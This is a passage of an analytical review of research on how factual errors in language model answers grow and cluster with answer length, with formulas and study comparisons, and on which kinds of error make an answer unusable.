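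Sinha and colleagues tested for contagion directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored each turn on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not count again. Then they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models were almost perfect at that turn, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. But Qwen3 models that reason before replying were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Contagion may therefore matter less for current reasoning models, although adding up numbers over many turns is very different from writing a page of facts.

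### Do errors doom long outputs?

The independence formula also underlies a well-known argument against today's language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

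Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview.

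Even if all three assumptions hold and reliability decays exponentially with length, the argument sets no lower limit on *e*, so the length at which the decay becomes a problem can keep growing. OpenAI reported that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers with web search contained no errors. If those answers averaged 500 tokens (a guess), a constant *e* of about 1 in 8,000 would produce that result. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue for optimism, since halving *e* doubles the length a model can manage. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which the formula converts to about one error in 10,000 steps.

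Another reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context or are otherwise decisive. They divide an answer into *k* key tokens and *n* − *k* others:

> P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

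The second error rate is close to zero, so reliability depends mostly on *k*. If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, or stops growing, the chance of a correct answer falls much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates on the same benchmark, so the predicted curves are not fitted to data.

This seems a good objection to counting risk per token, but it is less reassuring for factual answers. Arbuzov and colleagues include factual claims among the key tokens, so an answer with twice as many separate facts presumably has about twice as many key tokens. If *k* grows in proportion to the number of claims, the chance that the whole answer is correct still falls exponentially with the number of claims. Their model is most useful for a long argument that depends on a few decisions.

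Miranda instead questions the assumption that errors are permanent, and proposes testing a Markov chain with some chance of recovery at each step. A model that makes a false claim and then returns to true ones has recovered in the Markov sense, but its answer still contains the false claim. For a reader who needs an error-free answer, recovery helps only if the model removes the error before the reader sees it, for instance by revising a draft or by having a proof checker reject an invalid step. Miranda therefore suggests that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, which could be added without abandoning the models.

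Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy changes with length by running about 200,000 prompts on three reasoning models, with eight kinds of repetitive task such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. The formula (1 − *r*)<sup>length</sup>, with a constant error rate *r*, fitted the results poorly. In their alternative formula, accuracy stays close to 100% up to a certain length and then falls as a power of length, which is eventually much slower than exponential decay. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how the model weighs earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token, so errors at different positions are related. Their formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one.

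The beta-binomial model can't produce the initial plateau. When answers differ only in their constant error rates, the error-free share falls fastest at the start. So something other than a mixture of easy and hard problems seems to cause the plateau on these tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also argues that correlations between tokens govern how fast reliability declines, but on theoretical grounds.

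Evidence from older models gave some support to LeCun's worry. In training, a model continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the extra errors it caused in text generation. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step but only 0.40 with error accumulation. A claim-level error rate is also a poor guide to how errors accumulate.

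### A half-life for AI agents?

A similar debate concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of writing answers. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) examined results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, from the evaluation organisation METR. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This chance is called the *hazard rate* in survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability would be about 1/70 as long as the one it can do half the time.

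The model fit the data decently but not perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is about 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that replaces the exponential with a Weibull curve:

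> P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>κ</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the time scale. If κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Compared with the half-life model, these values predict higher success rates on very long tasks, but tasks must be much shorter to reach high reliability. With κ = 0.6, the 99% length is about 1/1,200 of the 50% length instead of 1/70. Another curve that fits the data slightly better puts the 99% length at about twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does. Ord calls these high-reliability figures "deeply uncertain", and the same caution applies to extrapolating from answers with a 50% success rate to answers with 99%.

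*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. We would also see a Weibull curve with κ below 1 if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder than others. The hazard could even rise within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. We likewise can't tell from a curve of success against length whether hard answers or contagious errors produced it.

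Running each task more than once shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every task were either always or never solved, two runs would both succeed as often as a single run does. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the chance of two successes would be the square of the chance of one. Real results fall between these extremes, closer to the first when the tasks differ more. Zhao cites an anonymous 2026 paper that applied this method to METR's data and found that hazards rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

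But that inference holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao found that they may not be. Four experiments used chains of simple arithmetic, with the first half of each long chain identical to a short chain. In one of them, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prompts for longer chains also contained longer lists of numbers, which seemed to cause most of the drop for that model and about half of it for a second one, gpt-oss-20b. A request for a longer essay doesn't usually lengthen the prompt, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller. If it carries over at all, an error rate measured on 20-claim answers is too low for 50-claim answers, and any of these formulas will overestimate how many of the longer answers are error-free.

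## Why do errors increase with length and occur together?

Long answers usually contain more errors than short ones because they contain more claims. The error rate per claim can also rise with length, probably because longer answers draw on facts the model knows less well. Errors cluster partly because some questions are harder than others and, in some tasks, because one error leads to another. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the intraclass correlation ρ for long factual answers, but a few studies report enough detail to make a rough one.

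### How the error rate changes with length

James Xu Zhao and colleagues varied the length of GPT-4o's answers in the 2025 paper *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Their automatic grader searched Wikipedia and then Google for support for each claim, and it agreed with human checkers on 89% of a sample of 786 claims. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

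These averages hide how inaccurate the added text is. Suppose that every 100 words contain the same number of claims, and that the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. The error rate *x* of words 101 to 500 then satisfies

> 9.5% = (100 × 5.5% + 400 × *x*) / 500

which gives *x* = 10.5%, nearly twice the rate in the first 100 words. The same method gives 10.1% for words 101 to 200 and 10.6% for words 201 to 500. So on these assumptions the error rate jumps after the first 100 words and then stays almost level. For the other subjects, it rises from 1.9% in the first 100 words to 3.4% in the next 400.

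A 500-word biography therefore contains about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one, rather than the five times as many that a constant error rate would produce. Even a small rise in the error rate can halve the share of error-free answers. For subjects other than people, a constant error rate of 1.9% would leave 32% of 500-word answers error-free, but the measured rate of 3.1% would leave 15%. These percentages assume 12 claims per 100 words and independent errors.

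The error rate per claim doesn't always rise with the length of an answer. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial requests, sorted the answers of the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of claims that were wrong or impossible to verify stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups. But the share of answers with at least one such claim rose from 43% to 81%, as we would expect if longer answers went wrong more often only because they contained more claims. Similarly, *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in AI-written stories grew roughly linearly with length.

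The difference may arise because GPT-4o had to write 500 words about obscure people as well as famous ones. A model that chooses its own length may write more when it has more reliable information, which would hide any effect of length on accuracy.

### Do models run out of reliable facts?

James Xu Zhao and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the fall in precision was *facts exhaustion*, in which a model uses up the facts it knows well and turns to ones it knows less well. They also considered two other possible causes. Early errors might lead to later ones, or a model might lose accuracy as the preceding text gets longer.

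Researchers tested the effect of earlier text by asking for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second covered their career in 200 words. They graded only the career part. Its precision fell from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life part grew from 100 to about 400 words, and rose slightly when the first part was about personal life. So a few hundred words of earlier text had almost no effect on precision by themselves.

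A test of facts exhaustion compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers split between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with a separate answer for each topic and 88.3% with one answer covering both. The other pairs of topics gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points. Every answer was the same length, so the likely cause is how much GPT-4o had to write on each topic. The same arithmetic as before gives an error rate of about 12% for the first 200 words on a topic and about 16% for the next 200.

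This is good evidence that asking for more on one topic lowers accuracy, but the model may not be running out of knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says he became Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. The 200-word version gives the year as 2009, which the paper marks as an error. GPT-4o could produce the 2010 date, but didn't in the longer answer.

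This kind of lapse seems to be common, at least in small models. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered five factual questions on each of 600 topics, first one at a time and then combined into a single request. Almost all the models got more facts right when the questions came one at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

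Facts exhaustion is a poor explanation for that fall, because the request fixed which facts the model had to give. But the later questions may have been harder. A language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles, and it could easily have started with the most prominent facts. Asking the five questions in random order would show whether their difficulty explains the fall.

### What the autocorrelation test misses

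James Xu Zhao and colleagues also tested whether errors come close together within an answer. They turned each answer into a series of labels, with *x*<sub>t</sub> = 1 if claim *t* was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the *autocorrelation*, which measures how well each label predicts the one *k* places later:

> *r*<sub>k</sub> = [sum from *t* = 1 to *N* − *k* of (*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)(*x*<sub>t+k</sub> − *x̄*)] / [sum from *t* = 1 to *N* of (*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)²]

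Here *N* is the number of claims in the answer and *x̄* is the mean of its labels. Averaged over all answers, *r*<sub>1</sub> was about 0.1, and the values for claims further apart were close to zero. They took this to mean that errors are only weakly related and do not build up over an answer.

That conclusion is fair for contagion between neighboring claims, but the test can't show whether some answers are worse than others throughout, because it subtracts *x̄*, the answer's own error rate. Suppose half of all answers have an error rate of 2% and the other half 30%, with independent errors inside each answer. The intraclass correlation is then about 0.15, yet the expected value of *r*<sub>1</sub> is slightly negative (−1/*N*) in both halves. The beta-binomial model from the previous section also gives −1/*N*, whatever the value of ρ. Error-free answers can't contribute to the test because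 both sums are zero.

The share of error-free answers depends heavily on which kind of correlation the errors have. If errors are independent, 36% of 50-claim answers with a 2% error rate per claim are error-free. A Markov chain with a correlation of 0.1 between neighboring claims raises that share to 40%, while an intraclass correlation of 0.1, which applies to every pair of claims in an answer, raises it to 71%.

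Even the 0.1 may not come from one error causing another. Splitting answers into very small claims can turn one mistake, such as the one about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, into two neighboring errors.

### Does one error lead to another?

Researchers call this effect *hallucination snowballing*, after a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues. In their tests on short questions, models defended an early wrong answer with further false claims, which they rejected when asked about them separately. Several later experiments tested for the same effect in longer answers by changing an early part of the text.

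James Xu Zhao and colleagues put errors into the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than in the original biographies, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate (91.2% versus 90.8%). But a wrong birthday is a mild test because few later claims depend on it, and a wrong profession might cause more later errors.

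Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced that fact, and had the model continue. With the right fact in place, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, it fell about as much when the replacement was a different wrong fact. When asked directly, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they weren't defending something they knew to be false.

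The drop to 48.1% probably exaggerates how much harm the first error did. Sadi and colleagues had picked answers in which the model later built on its wrong fact, and claims built on a wrong fact are usually wrong too. The new continuations didn't have to meet that condition, so they would probably have contained fewer errors whatever replaced the first fact. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been independent of the first.

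In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) counted how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers from freely available models. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after another unsupported claim with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely with the 8-billion-parameter version. In most of the models tested, unsupported claims also became more frequent towards the end of an answer.

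The opening statement of the paper's abstract, that bigger language models are less reliable, is misleading. On the same questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. The comparison of ratios is also biased against better models. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that follow a supported one are unsupported, so its ratio could not exceed 1.35 even if every unsupported claim were followed by another.

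Hard topics could also explain part of the pattern. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by excluding answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, and the effect remained. But the remaining answers still include some with 10% errors and others with 60%, and a claim that follows an error is more likely to come from an answer with 60%.

### Errors in tasks with exact answers

The clearest evidence of contagion comes from tasks that don't rely on remembered facts. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on SALT, a benchmark they introduced in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Its tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of Python code and writing the complement of a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. Each task has only one right answer, so a program can grade every number or letter without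 a human or model judge.

Models were more accurate early in their answers than later. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, a later item had only about a 50% chance of being right. Reasoning models also showed this pattern, although the errors that Sinha and colleagues planted in running totals did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before replying.

Some of this association may come from the scoring. SALT compares each item in an answer with the correct item at the same position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it can count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly.

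Amit and colleagues therefore also edited partly written answers, using only the DNA task. They changed some letters from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then had the model write the next letter again. The edits kept the number of letters the same, so they couldn't shift the position of later letters. On average, adding errors made the next letter 23 percentage points less likely to be right, while correcting errors made it 12 points more likely. After adjusting each effect for the other, the share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

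Accuracy also fell with length after Amit and colleagues adjusted for earlier errors, by 43 points in total. About 95% of this fall had happened by the 67th letter. They didn't assign lengths at random, so this association doesn't establish that length caused the fall.

They describe the fall as "bounded", but it levels off at a very low accuracy. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct next letter when there are no earlier errors drops from 92% at the start of an answer to about 23% at the greatest length. A random guess among four letters is right 25% of the time. Accuracy may stop falling because it can't get much worse than guessing, so I don't expect errors in factual answers to level off at the same length.

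### Why the two studies differ

Planted errors reduced the accuracy of later text much more in DNA sequences than in GPT-4o's biographies, where they had little effect, partly because the researchers planted fewer errors in the biographies. In the DNA task, accuracy on the next letter changed by about 0.42 points for each one-point change in the accuracy of the earlier text. The one altered sentence in each biography was a small part of the text, so at that rate it would lower later accuracy by less than one point, which would be easy to miss.

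The second sentence is a better comparison because the altered sentence was the only text before it. At the DNA rate, the altered sentence's 14-point loss of precision should have lowered the second sentence's precision by about 6 points, but it fell by 0.5. So the number of errors doesn't explain everything.

The task probably matters more. To continue a DNA sequence, a model has to keep track of its position in the original, and wrong letters make that harder. By contrast, GPT-4o can recall an actor's films even after getting the actor's birthday wrong. But the studies also used different models. The DNA results are averages over many models, some far weaker than GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task.

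An experiment could test these explanations against each other by giving the same models both kinds of task. For the factual task, researchers could fix a list of facts about each person, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did, and request them in random order. They would first ask for each fact separately to learn what the model knows. Then they would supply partly written answers of several lengths, with 0%, 15% or 50% of the earlier facts wrong, and measure accuracy on the next fact. The DNA task would use the same lengths and shares of planted errors.

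If facts exhaustion explains why errors increase with length, the planted errors and the length of the text should hardly affect accuracy, because the model can no longer choose the easy facts first. If errors are contagious, accuracy should fall as the share of planted errors rises. The test should include planted errors that bear on the next fact, such as a wrong birth year before an age, and unrelated ones, because contagion may be limited to facts that depend on each other.

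The cause would affect what developers and users should do. If models run out of well-known facts, asking for shorter answers or ones that cover more topics would reduce the error rate. If early errors lead to later ones, checking the opening of an answer before the model writes the rest would be more useful.

### Errors across a conversation

An error in one answer could also lead to errors in later answers, because a chatbot usually processes the whole conversation before replying. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD* with 500 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model wrote follow-up questions based on the replies, until each conversation had three replies. Outside coding, the tested models had to cite a source for each claim, and a claim counted as wrong if the source didn't exist or didn't support it.

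The questions were deliberately difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best in this early 2026 test, but still got between 29% and 33% of its claims wrong in law, research and medicine.

In those three subjects, error rates rose in later replies. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found some direct evidence. In conversations about research papers, models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the false references from their first replies. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated the largest share, 34 of 166.

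In coding, however, error rates fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this happened because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing a single function. If so, harder follow-up questions could have raised error rates in the other subjects. Asking a model the same follow-up questions in a new conversation would separate the effect of their difficulty from the effect of earlier mistakes.

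### How strongly do errors cluster?

None of these studies reports ρ, but two give enough information about neighboring claims for a rough estimate. If the error rate is steady through an answer, the correlation between errors in neighboring claims is the chance of an error after a wrong claim minus the chance of an error after a right one. In the beta-binomial model, this correlation equals ρ.

When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked five questions per request, accuracy was about 45% after a correct fact and 30% after a wrong one, a correlation of about 0.15. They describe a "momentum" effect, with accuracy of 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. A beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.15, in which accuracy varies between topics but no fact affects the next, predicts about 62% and 23%. Differences in difficulty between topics could therefore account for most of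 the momentum. The test included such differences by design, because half of the topics came from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones.

Chakrabarti's figures are similar. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 29% of claims after a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% after an unsupported one. The correlation was 0.21 for this model and 0.06 for the smallest model.

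If ρ were between 0.1 and 0.2 for a model with an error rate of 2%, between 71% and 80% of its 50-claim answers would be error-free. This is a large extrapolation, because the estimates of ρ come from small models that got a third or more of their claims wrong. Any contagion between neighboring claims would also inflate these estimates, and the 0.15 estimate is further inflated because it combines models of different ability.

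Counts of errors per answer avoid the assumption about neighbors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives such counts for 40 answers that three AI tools wrote about a set of documents. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) gives them for 4,000 answers in Arabic. If errors were independent and answers were equally long, the error-free share would be about e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the average number of errors per answer:

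| Answers | Errors per answer | Error-free if independent | Actually error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (10 answers) | 1.6 | 20% | 60% |
| NotebookLM (15 answers) | 0.4 | 67% | 87% |
| ChatGPT (15 answers) | 0.6 | 55% | 60% |
| Arabic corpus (4,000 answers) | 0.6 | 55% | 55% |

Gemini made about 16 errors, all in four of its ten answers. This looks like strong clustering, but the samples are too small to compare the tools, and differences in answer length could explain some of the pattern.

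The Arabic answers show no clustering by this measure. That may be partly because *HalluTruthQA-4K* counts wrong passages instead of wrong claims. A long passage with several false claims counts as one error, which would hide the most severe clusters. The error-free share also depends on how the dataset's creators chose the answers, so the exact match may be a coincidence.

*AgenticFinBench* instead measures concentration by the share of all unconfirmed claims found in the worst 10% of questions, which ranged from 38% to 93% across 18 system configurations. These numbers can help a reviewer decide which answers to check, but they are hard to interpret as evidence of clustering. Even if errors were independent and averaged one per answer, the worst 10% of equally long answers would contain about 30% of them. If fewer than a tenth of answers had any error, the worst 10% would contain every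 error, whether or not errors clustered.

A direct estimate of ρ requires only claim labels grouped by answer. If *q* is the share of pairs of claims from the same answer in which both are wrong, then

> ρ = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For example, if 2% of claims are wrong and both claims are wrong in 0.3% of pairs, ρ is about 0.13. Fan and colleagues graded up to five claims from each answer in law, research and medicine, which gives up to ten pairs per answer. One could therefore use their existing labels to estimate ρ for every model they tested, including several much stronger than those behind the rough figures above.

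## Which errors make an answer unusable?

Whether an error makes an answer unusable depends on what the user requires. The user might need no errors, no major errors, at most a few errors, an expected loss below some limit, or enough information for the task. Suppose each answer has 50 claims, 2% of claims are wrong, a tenth of errors are major, and errors are independent. Then 36% of answers contain no errors, but 90% contain no major errors.

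### Five requirements and their formulas

The strictest requirement that looks only at errors is that there are none. As before, an answer meets it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Another user may only mind *major* errors, meaning those serious enough to affect the decision at hand. Cecil and Freedman give examples from chatbot advice about amniocentesis, a test during pregnancy. A false claim about whether the procedure involves stirrups seemed unlikely to hurt anyone, but one about how much bleeding is normal afterwards could. If a share *s* of errors is major, each claim has a chance *sp* of being a major error, so

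> P(no major error) = (1 − *sp*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 2%, *n* = 50 and *s* = 10%, this is 0.998<sup>50</sup>, or 90%. OpenAI uses this requirement when it counts answers with a major incorrect claim.

A third user may accept up to *k* errors of any kind. There are C(*n*, *i*) ways to choose which *i* claims are wrong, so the chance of at most *k* errors is a binomial sum:

> P(at most *k* errors) = sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>

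An answer has a 36.4% chance of having no errors, a 37.2% chance of having exactly one and an 18.6% chance of having exactly two. So 74% of answers have at most one error and 92% have at most two.

The rules "no major error" and "at most two errors" pass similar shares of answers here, but not the same answers. An answer whose only error is major passes only the second rule, while an answer with three minor errors passes only the first.

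Someone who can put a cost on errors may prefer to limit the expected loss. If a major error costs *a* and a minor one costs *b*, and the costs add up, then

> Expected loss per answer = *np* × (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose a minor error takes an hour to fix and a major one takes 50. The expected loss is then 5.9 hours per answer, and major errors account for 85% of it. Because this is an average over many answers, a reader can use it to judge whether relying on such answers is worthwhile, but not to tell which of them are usable.

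Finally, an answer with no errors may still leave out something the user needs. If a task requires *m* pieces of information and each has an independent chance *c* of appearing, the answer is complete with probability *c*<sup>*m*</sup>. With five required pieces and a 95% chance for each, 77% of answers are complete. If completeness is also independent of errors, 70% of answers are complete and have no major error.

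Clustering affects these requirements in different ways. The table compares independent errors with the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.1, assuming that a random tenth of errors is major:

| Requirement | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 36% | 71% |
| At most one error | 74% | 82% |
| At most two errors | 92% | 87% |
| No major error | 90% | 92% |

Clustering nearly doubles the share of answers with no errors but hardly changes the share with no major error, because major errors are so rare in this example that few answers would contain two of them even without clustering. So an evaluator who wants to know how often answers contain a major error may gain more from measuring *s* well than from measuring ρ. Clustering doesn't change the expected loss, which depends only on the average number of errors of each kind.

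### How strict should the requirement be?

The best argument for requiring no errors is that the reader doesn't know which claims are wrong. An answer with one error in 50 claims is 98% accurate, but a reader who needs to avoid that error has to check all 50, even if a 2% error rate is considered acceptable.

An error's severity also depends on what the reader does with the answer, which a grader usually can't know. In its translation guidelines, Transius, a research center at the University of Geneva, warns that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant impact elsewhere.

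Even experts can't always tell right away how serious an error is. The doctors who reviewed disputed sections for Cecil and Freedman said in 12% of their judgments that they would need to do more research. After reading earlier reviewers' comments, they classed about two thirds of these cases as major errors.

However, a strict rule rejects many useful answers. In the example above, it rejects 64% of answers, and 85% of those contain only minor errors. Longer answers are also more likely to fail, so a developer could satisfy the rule by making the model brief or vague. The alternatives to an AI answer, such as textbooks, newspapers and colleagues, are also sometimes wrong, but people still get useful information from them.

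Users' tolerance of errors is weaker evidence for relaxing the rule. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a finding that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. People who don't check an answer can be satisfied with it because they never discover its errors.

Requiring "no major error" seems the best default when the evaluator knows what the answers are for and can define "major" accordingly. There is a much stronger case for a stricter rule when the purpose is unknown or when other people will copy the text into their own documents.

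### Why claim checking misses omissions

A claim checker starts from the claims in the answer, so it never examines a fact that the answer leaves out. If a model deletes the most important sentence from an accurate answer, the remaining claims are still accurate and factual precision stays about the same. The recall part of F1@K doesn't solve this, because any *K* supported claims give full recall.

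*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found omissions of this kind in current chatbots. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models answered as if one nation's rules applied everywhere, without the necessary caveats. A checker that found the rule on an official website could easily mark the claim as supported.

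Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how well existing scores detect missing or false key information. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six datasets, each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then produced two altered versions of every answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false, with as few other changes as possible.

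One question asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The first sentence of the original answer called him a leader of the Apache. The version with the omission dropped this sentence and kept two about his role and reputation. The false version changed "Apache" to "Sioux", but the same sentence still placed him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

FActScore changed little when the key information was missing or false. For questions with one specific answer, it was 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% with the key information missing and 76.6% with it false. For open-ended requests such as biographies, the scores were 83.6%, 83.6% and 78.8%. We would expect the drop for false answers to be small. Answers to the specific questions contained about 22 claims, so one more wrong claim lowers the score by 4.5 points, and a drop of 6 points corresponds to about 1.3 claims.

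Wanner and colleagues proposed a set of measures called VITAL to detect such changes. A model labels each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without regard to whether it is true. Another list, which a model draws up from source documents, contains the facts that a good answer should include, with the vital ones marked. The measures look only at vital claims and vital facts. The results for questions with one specific answer were:

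| Measure | Original | Key information missing | Key information false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Vital claims that are supported | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Vital facts that the answer includes | 52% | 27% | 37% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45% | 42% | 90% |
| Answers missing any vital fact | 54% | 68% | 68% |

One version of the "no major error" requirement is to flag an answer if any vital claim in it is unsupported. This check flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the originals, so using it to reject answers would discard nearly half of the unaltered ones. Some originals probably did contain a wrong vital claim, and others may have contained true ones that the source documents didn't mention, so 45% is not simply a false-alarm rate.

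Omissions were much harder to catch. The share of vital facts included fell by about half on average in answers with an omission, so this measure is useful for comparing models. But checking individual answers for any missing vital fact flagged 68% of those with an omission and 54% of the originals.

For open-ended requests, the vital-claim check flagged 74% of falsified answers and 53% of originals, and the missing-fact check flagged around 90% of every version. Part of the problem is deciding which claims are vital. The labeling model marked about 4 of 22 claims as vital in answers to specific questions, but 11 of 29 in open-ended answers. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their job. An evaluator would need to know why the user wanted the biography to decide.

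GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them and graded them, so these percentages may not carry over to other models. FActScore's insensitivity should carry over, because it results from weighting every claim equally.

### Do readers overlook errors or discount them?

If people only cared about major errors, their overall ratings could be a convenient measure of usability. The medical study by Cecil and Freedman allows a comparison of such ratings with detailed checks. Readers rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 3. Answers with a larger share of sections containing errors tended to get lower average ratings, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.39). Most answers contained at least one error, yet low ratings were rare. Even among answers of one or two sections in which every section had an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

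A weak correlation could mean that readers missed the errors, or that they noticed them and reasonably decided they didn't matter. Even a reader who judged severity perfectly would rate an answer with one dangerous error low and an answer with five trivial errors high, which would weaken the correlation with the share of sections.

Some evidence suggests that readers discount minor errors. The doctors who reviewed the disputed sections could class an error as "too minor to matter", and by the end about 40% of their judgments were minor errors, 44% were major errors and 15% were no error. The first readers' instructions were also more lenient than the doctors'. They defined a correct section as one "sufficiently accurate to share with the patient or caregiver" and did not require readers to verify references, whereas the doctors could count an invented reference as a minor error.

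But readers overlooking errors probably explains more of the gap than readers noticing errors and discounting them. Under the instructions, a single incorrect statement could make an answer inaccurate, and the middle rating was for answers that were mostly accurate but included some errors. A reader who noticed an error and thought it unimportant could have chosen that rating instead of the top one. Discounting also poorly explains why readers missed major errors, which the doctors defined as those that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

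The medical professionals among the first readers caught 12% of the sections that doctors later judged to have errors, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. Professionals may be quicker to dismiss trivial mistakes. But they were also the only group that didn't have to look anything up, so they may have relied on memory and missed more. The comparison is rough because the groups read different answers.

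A better test would compare the ratings of answers with only minor errors to the ratings of answers with at least one major error. If readers were discounting minor errors, only the first group should get high ratings. Cecil and Freedman have published their data, so other researchers could try this.

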